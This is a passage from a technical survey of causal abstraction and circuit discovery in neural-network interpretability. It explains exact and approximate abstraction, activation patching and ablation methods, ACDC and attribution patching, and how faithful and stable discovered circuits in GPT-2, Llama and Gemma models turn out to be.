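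In a second example, $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. The only allowed interventions set $X_1$ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. Setting $X_1$ to 1 in the first model gives the state (1, 1), and so does setting both variables to 1 in the second. If $\omega$ pairs these interventions, each model is an exact transformation of the other, although only the first has an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar case, where a simple model remains an exact transformation after losing one of its causal links. An exact transformation is therefore weak evidence for any particular arrow unless the allowed interventions are varied enough to test that arrow.

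The loophole in the second example comes from choosing $\omega$ freely. Beckers and Halpern close it by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$. An intervention on $L$ corresponds to an intervention on $H$ only if $\tau$ maps the states that the first leaves possible onto exactly those that the second leaves possible. In the example, $\tau$ leaves states unchanged, so "set $X_1$ to 1" must translate as "set $X_1$ to 1", and the two models no longer match. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) achieves something similar in a theory that starts from probabilities instead of equations, where a single map also determines how interventions translate.

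Beckers and Halpern also require $\tau$ to reach every state of $H$. Without this condition, $H$ could include a switch that is always on in $L$ and specify arbitrary behaviour for when it is off, which nothing in $L$ could confirm or refute. Their stricter relation, strong abstraction, also requires every possible intervention on $H$ to have a counterpart on $L$.

### Constructive abstraction

Interpretability researchers mostly use constructive abstraction, a strong abstraction in which $\tau$ computes each variable of $H$ from its own group of variables in $L$, with a separate function for each group. The groups do not overlap, and any remaining variables of $L$ are ignored. Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most common kind of abstraction in practice, and *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) describes it as the stricter and typically more useful notion.

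Groups cannot overlap because it might then be impossible to set the high-level variables independently. Beckers and Halpern imagine a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels and a simple model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. A causal model with two separate variables would suggest that one count can be set to any value while the other stays free, which is impossible here. Similarly, an algorithm with variables for both $a+b$ and $b+c$ would not be a constructive abstraction of Network A, since $b$ would belong to two groups.

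Intervening on only some of the variables in a group causes a different problem. For example, a detailed model might describe an object by its velocity, height and mass, while a simpler model has only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, because velocity and height can still take any value. Beckers and Halpern's rule therefore translates this intervention as "do nothing", although changing the mass does change the energies. They solve this by removing the intervention from the allowed list.

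Network A has the same problem if its units can hold any number. If $a$ is forced to 4, $a+b$ can still take any value, so the rule would translate the intervention as "do nothing", even though it changes the output from 6 to 9 on the inputs 1, 2, 3. Geiger and colleagues avoid this by defining $\omega$ only for interventions that set whole groups. This makes the theory consistent, but an exact abstraction then can't predict the effect of editing one member of a group, so an engineer who wants to change a single neuron may need the detailed model.

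### Marginalising and merging

Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations, applied in order, produce the grouping behind any constructive abstraction. Network A needs all three to become $(a+b)+c$:

1. Marginalisation removes variables and connects their parents directly to their children. Removing $c$ changes the output rule to $a + b + z$.
2. Variable merge combines each group of variables into one. The units $a$ and $b$ become a single variable whose values are pairs, such as (4, 5).
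3. Value merge treats different values of a variable as the same. The pairs (4, 5) and (2, 7) both become $S = 9$.

Each operation has conditions. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that marginalisation is exact in an acyclic model if no allowed intervention acts on the removed variables, or if those variables have no children. Someone who marginalises $c$ can therefore no longer ask what happens when $c$ alone changes.

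Value merge fails if the merged values have different effects. If Network A instead computed $2a + b + c$, the pairs (4, 5) and (5, 4) would both map to $S = 9$, but with $z = 3$ the outputs would be 16 and 17. No rule that uses only $S$ and $z$ could give both.

Experimenters once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their trials gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and Rubenstein and colleagues cite the view that LDL is harmful and HDL protective. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so the sum is not a usable variable in the causal model. Sums and averages are valid in special cases. For instance, averaging a set of causes and a set of effects in a linear model is exact if each cause has the same total effect.

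Merging values that have the same effects can improve an explanation. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* gives the example of a researcher who may combine treatment levels if they lead to the same outcomes. Geiger and colleagues borrow another example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

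Geiger and colleagues also reduce a complete hand-built network to an algorithm. The network receives two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the two answers. In the network, four hidden neurons hold the differences between the codes of the first two shapes, and four more do the same for the other pair. The three operations work as follows:

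- Marginalisation removes the hidden neurons in later layers.
- Variable merge turns each group of four neurons into one variable.
- Value merge reads a group as "equal" if all four differences are zero and as "unequal" otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues checked the commuting equation by computer, using only hidden values that occur on real inputs. With three shapes there are 81 inputs. Each intervention on both groups uses three inputs, one for the run itself and one to supply the values for each group, so there are $81^3$ or 531,441 interventions. When they trained a network of the same shape, they could not tell from its weights whether it implemented the algorithm. They had to learn a rotation of the hidden layer, and the algorithm was a constructive abstraction of the rotated network. A bijective translation followed by the three operations is now the standard way to relate an algorithm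 to features spread over many neurons.

Merging variables can turn an acyclic graph into a cyclic one, as with the groups of nodes in the previous section. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The detailed model has separate variables for every pass through the list. For each position, they merge the variables from all the passes and keep only the final value. The merged variables then depend on each other in a cycle, and any sorted list satisfies the equations. Rubenstein and colleagues also obtain cycles when they replace a process that unfolds over time with the equilibrium it settles into. In both cases the cycle has a clear meaning because it summarises a longer, acyclic calculation.

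### Which algorithms the two networks implement

Both algorithms are exact constructive abstractions of Network A. For $(a+b)+c$ the researcher groups $a$ with $b$ and ignores $c$, and for $a+(b+c)$ they group $b$ with $c$ and ignore $a$. On the inputs 1, 2, 3, the results are:

| Intervention on Network A | Network A's output | $(a+b)+c$ | $a+(b+c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ to 4, $b$ to 5 | 12 | $S$ to 9, output 12 | no counterpart |
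| $b$ to 5, $c$ to 6 | 12 | no counterpart | $T$ to 11, output 12 |
| $a$ to 4 | 9 | no counterpart | no counterpart |

The agreement holds for any values $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If someone forces $a$ to $\alpha$ and $b$ to $\beta$, the network outputs $\alpha + \beta + z$, and so does $(a+b)+c$ with $S$ set to $\alpha + \beta$. The same argument works for $b$, $c$ and $T$.

For Network B, $(a+b)+c$ is again exact, with $S$ equal to $p$ and $q$ ignored. The other algorithm does not fit because it needs a variable $T = y + z$, which the hidden layer does not contain. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 both give $p = 3$ and $q = 3$, but $T$ should be 5 for the first and 4 for the second. No function of $p$ and $q$ can give two answers for the same state, so neither a rotation of the hidden layer nor a more complicated translation helps. The algorithm fails because the hidden layer does not preserve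 the difference between $x$ and $y$. A network whose hidden layer preserves every input presents no such obstacle, which is one reason for the worry that researchers could match almost any algorithm to it.

Network B is a constructive abstraction of Network A, since $p$ corresponds to $a + b$ and $q$ to $c$. The reverse is false, because $x + y$ does not determine $x$. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations can be chained, so any algorithm that is an exact transformation of Network B is also one of Network A. More detailed networks therefore tend to have more abstractions, and we learn less about them by finding one.

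Network A implements both algorithms in the sense that each correctly predicts the result of every intervention that has a counterpart in it. Someone who wants to control the output through $a + b$ can rely on the first and ignore the second. But the claim that the network adds $a$ and $b$ first is false if it describes the order of operations, because Network A adds all three numbers in a single step. The order comes from how the researcher groups the variables. Constructive abstraction requires the grouped variables to have the right effects, and algorithms with incompatible orders of operations can all meet that requirement. Rubenstein and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that there is no such thing as a "correct" model, and they offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations.

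### A category-theoretic account

The definitions so far come from different papers with different technical assumptions. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring many of them together with category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. They describe a model by the queries it can answer. One query might ask for the output given the inputs, and another for the output given the inputs and a value, still to be chosen, that someone forces on $S$. A high-level query $Q_H$ and a low-level query $Q_L$ are consistent if

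$$Q_H \circ \tau = \tau \circ Q_L.$$

Translating and then answering the high-level query must give the same result as answering the low-level query and then translating. A family of maps that always satisfies this condition is called a natural transformation in category theory, and Lorenz and Tull define abstractions as natural transformations between queries.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two kinds of abstraction by the direction in which queries are translated. An upward abstraction translates a specific low-level intervention, such as "set $a$ to 4 and $b$ to 5", into a high-level one, "set $S$ to 9". Exact transformations have this form. A downward abstraction translates the general query "set $S$ to some value" into "set $a$ and $b$ to some values". Most papers present causal abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental for many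 of the common definitions. The downward form specifies once, for all values, which part of the network plays the role of $S$, whereas the upward form has to list the many interventions that set $S$ to 9.

Their framework also leads to a stricter relation, mechanism-level constructive abstraction. Ordinary constructive abstraction compares only the answers to queries, but the stricter version also requires each rule of the simple model to match a particular arrangement of the detailed model's parts. This seems closer to what circuit researchers mean when they say certain heads carry out a certain step. Lorenz and Tull prove which groupings satisfy the condition but leave open how often typical examples satisfy it, so it is not yet clear whether the relation would be a practical standard for trained networks.

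### Approximate abstraction

All of these relations either hold or fail, and a trained network will usually fail at least a few of the tests. Approximate abstraction replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. In Geiger and colleagues' general definition, the researcher makes three choices:

- how to measure the distance between the two sides of the commuting equation;
- how likely each intervention is;
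- how to summarise the distances in one number.

These choices can change the result. Suppose one model adds two whole numbers and a simple model adds only their last digits. For 17 and 25 the true sum is 42, which translates to a last digit of 2, but the simple model gives 7 + 5 = 12. The error is 10 when the two digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues use the average error, which is 4.5. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) proposes the maximum over interventions, which is 10. By a count of exact agreements, the simple model is right 55% of the time. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the most common score in interpretability research, also counts exact agreements, but only between outputs and only under interventions that copy activations from one run into another.

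A researcher who looks only at the average error can miss a small set of inputs on which the algorithm is always wrong, but one who uses the maximum error can reject a useful algorithm because of one rare failure. The average also depends on how likely each input is to be tested, so a researcher who tests mostly pairs of small digits will see few errors in the example above.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) give an example of approximate results in a real language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. They compared seven simple algorithms, each with one intermediate variable that held a single input, the sum of two inputs or the sum of all three. For each algorithm, they searched each layer for a part of the activation space that behaved like the intermediate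 variable.

Up to layer 4, the algorithms with a single input as the variable had high accuracy, so the model had not yet started to add. By layer 11, only the total of all three numbers remained. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sums of the other two pairs. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's attention, which gives the model access to the first number when it processes the second, but not to the third. None of the three sums fitted exactly, and the accuracies changed gradually from layer to layer.

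The algorithm whose variable held the total of all three numbers was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it is the least informative of the seven because it doesn't specify how the model reaches the total. A high score therefore means little without knowing how much of the model's computation the algorithm specifies. Pîslar and colleagues measure this by the number of inputs that an algorithm with internal structure explains. They then combine several algorithms, using different ones for different inputs and none for inputs that no algorithm explains well. At every level of accuracy, the combinations explained more inputs than the single algorithms, but requiring higher accuracy still left more inputs unexplained.

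## How circuit discovery draws the edges

Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Circuit discovery usually comes earlier, when researchers know that a network can do a task but not which of its parts it uses. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges even at the coarse level of attention heads and MLP layers, so most of the search is deciding which edges to leave out.

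### Patching a component

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the usual workflow for finding a circuit. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. They decide how finely to divide the network, then change components or connections one after another and discard those whose change has little effect on the metric.

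For example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. A suitable metric is the total probability of the numbers above 17 minus that of the others. The contrasting prompts have "01" in place of "17", which rules out almost nothing. Activation patching then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
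3. Measure how much the metric changes.
4. Repeat this for other components, average over many prompts, and keep the components whose effect passes a threshold.

In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the effect of a component $a$ on the metric $m$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

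where $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the component's value on the contrasting prompt.

The effect of a patch depends on what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that track the language. Neither patch will find a component that does the same thing on both prompts, even if it is essential. For instance, a pair of prompts about the leaders of two countries cannot reveal the components that establish that the answer is a country.

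### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Researchers can also replace an activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation). Using its value on another prompt, as in the steps above, is resampling ablation. Suppose a component outputs 11 for plural subjects and 9 for singular ones, and the next layer subtracts 10 and chooses a plural verb if the result is positive. On a plural prompt, the three methods give:

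| Replacement | Component's output | After subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1, plural |
| Zero | 0 | −10, far outside the normal range |
| Mean | 10 | 0, undecided |
| Resampling from a singular prompt | 9 | −1, singular |

Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, which the next layer relies on. A component that supplied only that constant would look important under zero ablation and irrelevant under the other two methods.

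Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that whether an edge belongs to a circuit can depend on the ablation method. Their example is a tiny transformer built to compute what share of the letters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge is left out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In the name-completion task, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation suits one who takes that behavior as given.

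A fourth method adds random noise to the representations of the input words. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that its success depends heavily on the amount of noise, since with slightly too little, a model may still recover the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that the choice of corruption method and metric could change the results, and recommends replacing key words with similar ones instead of adding noise.

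### Breaking a behaviour or restoring it

Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts activations from the contrasting prompt into a normal run and looks for what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts normal activations into a run on the contrasting prompt and looks for what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits that the results can differ:

- If $C$ is active only when both $A$ and $B$ are, noising either $A$ or $B$ breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them does not restore it.
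- If $C$ is active when at least one of $A$ and $B$ is, denoising either restores the behaviour, but noising only one of them has no effect.

Denoising alone would miss $A$ and $B$ in the first circuit, and noising alone would miss them in the second. Real networks contain redundant parts that behave like the second circuit.

Denoising a late component can also restore a prediction without revealing the earlier components involved. In another of their examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the prediction, because that output already reflects the head's contribution.

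### From components to edges

Patching a component changes what every later part receives from it, whereas patching an edge changes what only one part receives. In the earlier model with $M = 2X$ and $Y = X + M$, an input of 3 gives $Y = 9$. Suppose the contrasting input is 0:

- Patching the variable $X$ gives $Y = 0$.
- Patching only the edge from $X$ to $Y$ gives $0 + 6 = 6$.
- Patching only the edge from $X$ to $M$ gives $3 + 0 = 3$.

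The same operation is possible in a transformer because each part reads a sum of what earlier parts wrote. To patch the edge from $A$ to $B$, the experimenter changes $B$'s input from $h$ to

$$h - A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{patch}}$$

and leaves every other reader's input alone. This can show whether $A$ affects the output directly or only through $B$, which patching $A$ as a whole cannot.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which extends this to chosen routes. In their version, the change travels from one head to selected receivers through the residual stream and the MLP layers, but not through other attention heads. An arrow between two heads in their diagram may therefore represent an effect that passes through MLP layers the diagram does not show.

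### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues found the name-completion circuit by working backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56. For the contrasting prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated.

"Interpretability in the Wild" first patched each head's direct path to the output at the last word. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered as layer.head) greatly lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and these became the Name Mover Heads. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the difference, so these heads normally reduce it.

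Next, they looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries, which help determine where a head attends, and found 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads steer the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name. They receive information from four other heads active at the name's second occurrence. Two of those attend to the name's first occurrence, and the other two attend to the word after the first occurrence, relying on heads that copy information from one word to the next.

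This graph reflects the researchers' judgement as well as their measurements. Wang and colleagues did not trace what feeds into the Name Movers' values, because these heads seemed simply to copy the input word. They also set aside the Name Movers' keys, which they thought were unlikely to contain much task-specific information. An arrow may be missing from one of these routes only because nobody looked for it.

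### Automating the search

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, automates the removal of edges. It measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $G$ is the full graph and $H$ is what remains of it, ACDC works as follows:

1. Start with $H = G$, and order the nodes from output to input.
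2. At each node, remove one incoming edge $e$ temporarily by giving it its value from the contrasting prompt.
3. Remove the edge permanently if the increase in divergence is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

4. Continue until every edge that remains has had its turn.

For example, suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the current divergence is 0.30. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.35, ACDC drops that edge and compares the next one with 0.35. Many small increases can therefore add up, and whether ACDC keeps an edge depends on which others it has already removed. The order in which ACDC tested the edges affected the results in one of the paper's experiments.

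On the year-completion task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the name-completion task, it missed the heads that lower the correct name's logit unless the threshold was very low. It did not find them when the metric was the logit difference, as expected, because removing them increases that difference.

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids this with a linear approximation:

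$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ is the rate at which the metric changes as $a$ changes. Two forward runs and one backward run give the gradients and differences for every component at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the same method to score edges, averages each edge's scores over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages. If an edge raises the metric on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest, its scores average to zero and EAP discards it.

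The approximation can fail when the metric levels off. Suppose the metric $m$ equals $a$ until $a$ reaches 1, and stays at 1 for larger $a$. If $a$ is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, patching lowers the metric by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients use the average gradient between 3 and 0. The gradient is 1 for a third of that distance and 0 for the rest, so the average is $\tfrac{1}{3}$ and the estimate is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-3) = -1$, which matches the effect of patching.

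EAP-IG, a common method of this kind, moves the input from one prompt to the other in equal steps and averages the gradients. But an edge's activation may change a lot during one step and hardly at all during another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) therefore weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. The paper proves that when branches simply add up, this method always ranks them by the size of their effects, whereas integrated gradients may not.

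### Graphs over learned features

Marks and colleagues apply the same approach to features. They insert sparse autoencoders throughout a model and use the autoencoders' latents and errors as the nodes of the graph. They estimate each node's effect with attribution patching or integrated gradients and keep the nodes whose effects exceed a threshold. They then select edges the same way, with a separate threshold. Attribution patching, the simpler linear estimate, was accurate for most nodes but too low in some early parts of the model.

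"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested the method on choosing between singular and plural verbs. In Pythia-70M, about 100 feature and error nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. These counts favour the feature circuits, because a single error node can contain a whole vector of activity that the features don't explain. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream sharply reduced performance. The evaluation also left the first third of each circuit intact, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from those used to find the circuit.

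The circuits that the team interpreted by hand were much less complete. For sentences with a clause between the subject and its verb, such as those beginning "The girls that the teacher sees", the team studied 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each set accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*. Each graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt. The graph is built from a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. The transcoder's sparse features each read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of the paper, the largest replacement model had the same most likely next word as the original model on only 50% of prompts.

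To study one prompt, researchers make the replacement model match the original on it. They add error nodes for the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each word takes from the others, and the divisors the model uses to rescale activations. *Paper of the Day*, another account of the method, explains that all the interactions between features are then linear. The input to a feature is therefore a sum of separate contributions. For example, a feature with activity 2 and a fixed connection of strength 0.5 to another feature contributes 1 to that feature's input.

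The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, defines the edges as direct effects of active features, error nodes and input words on other features and on the output scores. In the name-completion task, such a graph could show a name's features contributing to the output through an attention head, but not why the head attended to that name, because the attention pattern is fixed. The graph would therefore leave out what the heads feeding the Name Movers' queries do. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic writes that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. The library also lets users change features and check the effects on the model, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

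### What an edge means

An arrow from $A$ to $B$ therefore expresses a different claim in each method:

| Method | Meaning of an edge from $A$ to $B$ |
|---|---|
| Path patching | Changing what $A$ sends to $B$ along the chosen routes changes the metric noticeably. |
| ACDC | Removing the edge, after earlier removals, raises the divergence by at least $\tau$. |
| Edge attribution patching | The edge's estimated effect, averaged over the prompts, is among the largest. |
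| Sparse feature circuits | The estimated effect of one feature on the metric through another passes a threshold. |
| Attribution graphs | On this prompt, with attention frozen, $A$ adds a certain amount to $B$'s input. |

Each of these means more than that $B$ takes input from $A$, which is true of almost every pair of parts in the full graph. The first four depend on the metric, the replacement values, the threshold and the prompts. An attribution graph needs no contrasting prompt, but it depends on the transcoder and on what the researcher freezes.

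### Faithful, complete and minimal

Researchers test a finished circuit by ablating everything outside it. Circuit faithfulness is high if the remaining network still behaves like the full model. Marks and colleagues measure it as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every node ablated. Wang and colleagues compare the average logit differences directly. Their circuit fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, which gives a faithfulness of 87%.

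That figure depends on the testing method. Miller and colleagues found that ablating edges instead of heads gave substantially higher scores, some well over 100%. Replacing mean ablation with resampling lowered the scores, as did ablating at every word position. The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 89%, while averaging the two ratios gives 138%.

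Scores also vary widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues took this as a warning that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu and colleagues showed that the most extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero, which happens when the full model barely prefers one answer. Extreme scores on such prompts are weak evidence against a circuit, but the differences between ablation methods remain.

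A faithful circuit can still omit part of the mechanism. If a model has two copies of a circuit and either can do the task, one copy alone is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should behave alike after losing any set $K$ of the circuit's nodes:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small,}$$

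where $F$ is the average logit difference. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the gap was small. But a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference.

Their third criterion, minimality, requires every node to matter after some set of other nodes is removed. Every head passed, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose a different set for each head.

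Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such judgements with statistical tests. They examined two circuits built into artificial transformers and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones. Their three strict tests were:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
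- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the rest of the network's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing most edges from paths added at random.

The built-in circuits behaved as expected. Among the discovered circuits, one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. Both came from toy models. The name-completion and year circuits, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three tests. About 20% of the edges in the name-completion circuit and 50% in the year circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

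The equivalence test is very strict, since a circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail. But passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often it would miss one.

The two GPT-2 circuits were also more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This shows that they are not arbitrary subnetworks, but the test is weak because even a large random circuit will usually omit something essential. With resampling ablation, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This anomaly disappeared with zero ablation, so the damage from removing a circuit is not a reliable measure of its quality.

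### How much circuits change

Different prompts from the same task can also produce different circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit discovery on 100 random resamples of each dataset, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72.

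Some of this variation is in the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of GPT-2 small's edges exactly, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the variation often exceeded the average. Better estimates can remove some of the noise. The method of Wu and colleagues gave circuits at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, and often more stable.

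Changing the settings can alter the circuit more than changing the data does. For the task with years, Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on one Llama model. Six produced circuits that disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so faithfulness gave little reason to choose between them. Yet one of these circuits had 10 edges, another had 28, and they shared only 3.

On the name-completion task, every circuit disagreed with the Llama model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do explain a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

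Evidence is mixed on whether rewording a prompt changes the circuit. Méloux and colleagues found fairly stable circuits when they paraphrased prompts, with an average index of 0.80. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately and concluded that different sentence templates use different circuits. Their clearest example is verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates formed two groups that shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Averaging over many prompts can also hide differences between templates, so a stable average does not show that the model uses one circuit for all of them.

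This matters for anyone who wants to edit a model. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt where patching it encouraged plural verbs, but patching the same circuit on another prompt encouraged singular ones. Training models with sparser weights did not clearly help, because it increased the overlap between circuits for different tasks as well as between circuits for different templates.

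Circuits can also share their most important parts and differ elsewhere. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) gives each edge a score instead of applying a cut-off to individual edges. Sun compared these scores in Gemma-2-2B across 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each number. Linking the kinds whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five groups, while a threshold of 0.4 gave one. At 0.6, problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, and the model's accuracy on such pairs sometimes differed by more than 20%. Whether the model uses "the same circuit" for all addition depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one.

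Researchers must also choose whether a component belongs to the circuit at every word position or only at some. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that existing automatic methods treat a component as equally relevant at every position. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, counted a head as part of their circuit only at particular words.

### From locations to an algorithm

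A circuit that passes these tests is good evidence that certain locations affect a behaviour, for the prompts and interventions used. The edges do not show what information passes along them or what each node does with it, so Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to find out. To check that the Name Movers copy names, they passed the representations of names through each head's weights. The right name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

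They also tested whether the heads that detect repetition pass on the repeated name or its position in the sentence. Patching in activations from sentences with different names in the same positions had little effect, but patching from sentences with altered position information greatly reduced the logit difference. The heads therefore mostly pass on the position. The graph would have had the same arrows if they had passed on the name.

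If the model follows this algorithm and finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeats the correct name, and the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Repeating the wrong name once more instead lowered the share to 0.4%. This supports the role of repetition in the algorithm, although Wang and colleagues note that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit.

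Network A from the previous section fits both $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 and a contrasting input of all zeros, patching its hidden units one at a time changes the output from 6 to 5, 4 and 3 respectively. All three units therefore belong in the circuit, but the edges alone do not distinguish between the two algorithms.

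## When tests of dependence give the wrong graph

Researchers usually draw an arrow between two parts of a network because a test shows that one depends on the other. They either check whether the two vary together, or change one and see whether the other responds. Both kinds of test can mislead even when run correctly, because a real cause does not always produce a detectable dependence.

### Copies that look independent

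Suppose $X$ is 0 or 1 at random, and $Y$ and $Z$ both copy it. The true graph is $Y \leftarrow X \rightarrow Z$. Once we know $Z$, we also know $Y$, so $X$ gives no further information about $Y$, and the two are independent given $Z$. Someone who treats this independence as evidence of a missing arrow will delete $X \rightarrow Y$, although $X$ causes $Y$. Conditioning on $Y$ removes $X \rightarrow Z$ in the same way, so the resulting graph has no arrows, even though the three variables are always equal.

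Methods that infer causal graphs from observations usually assume the causal faithfulness condition, which is unrelated to circuit faithfulness. Under this condition, the graph must imply every independence in the data. A rule called d-separation specifies which independences a graph implies. Two variables joined by an arrow are never d-separated, so the copies violate the condition.

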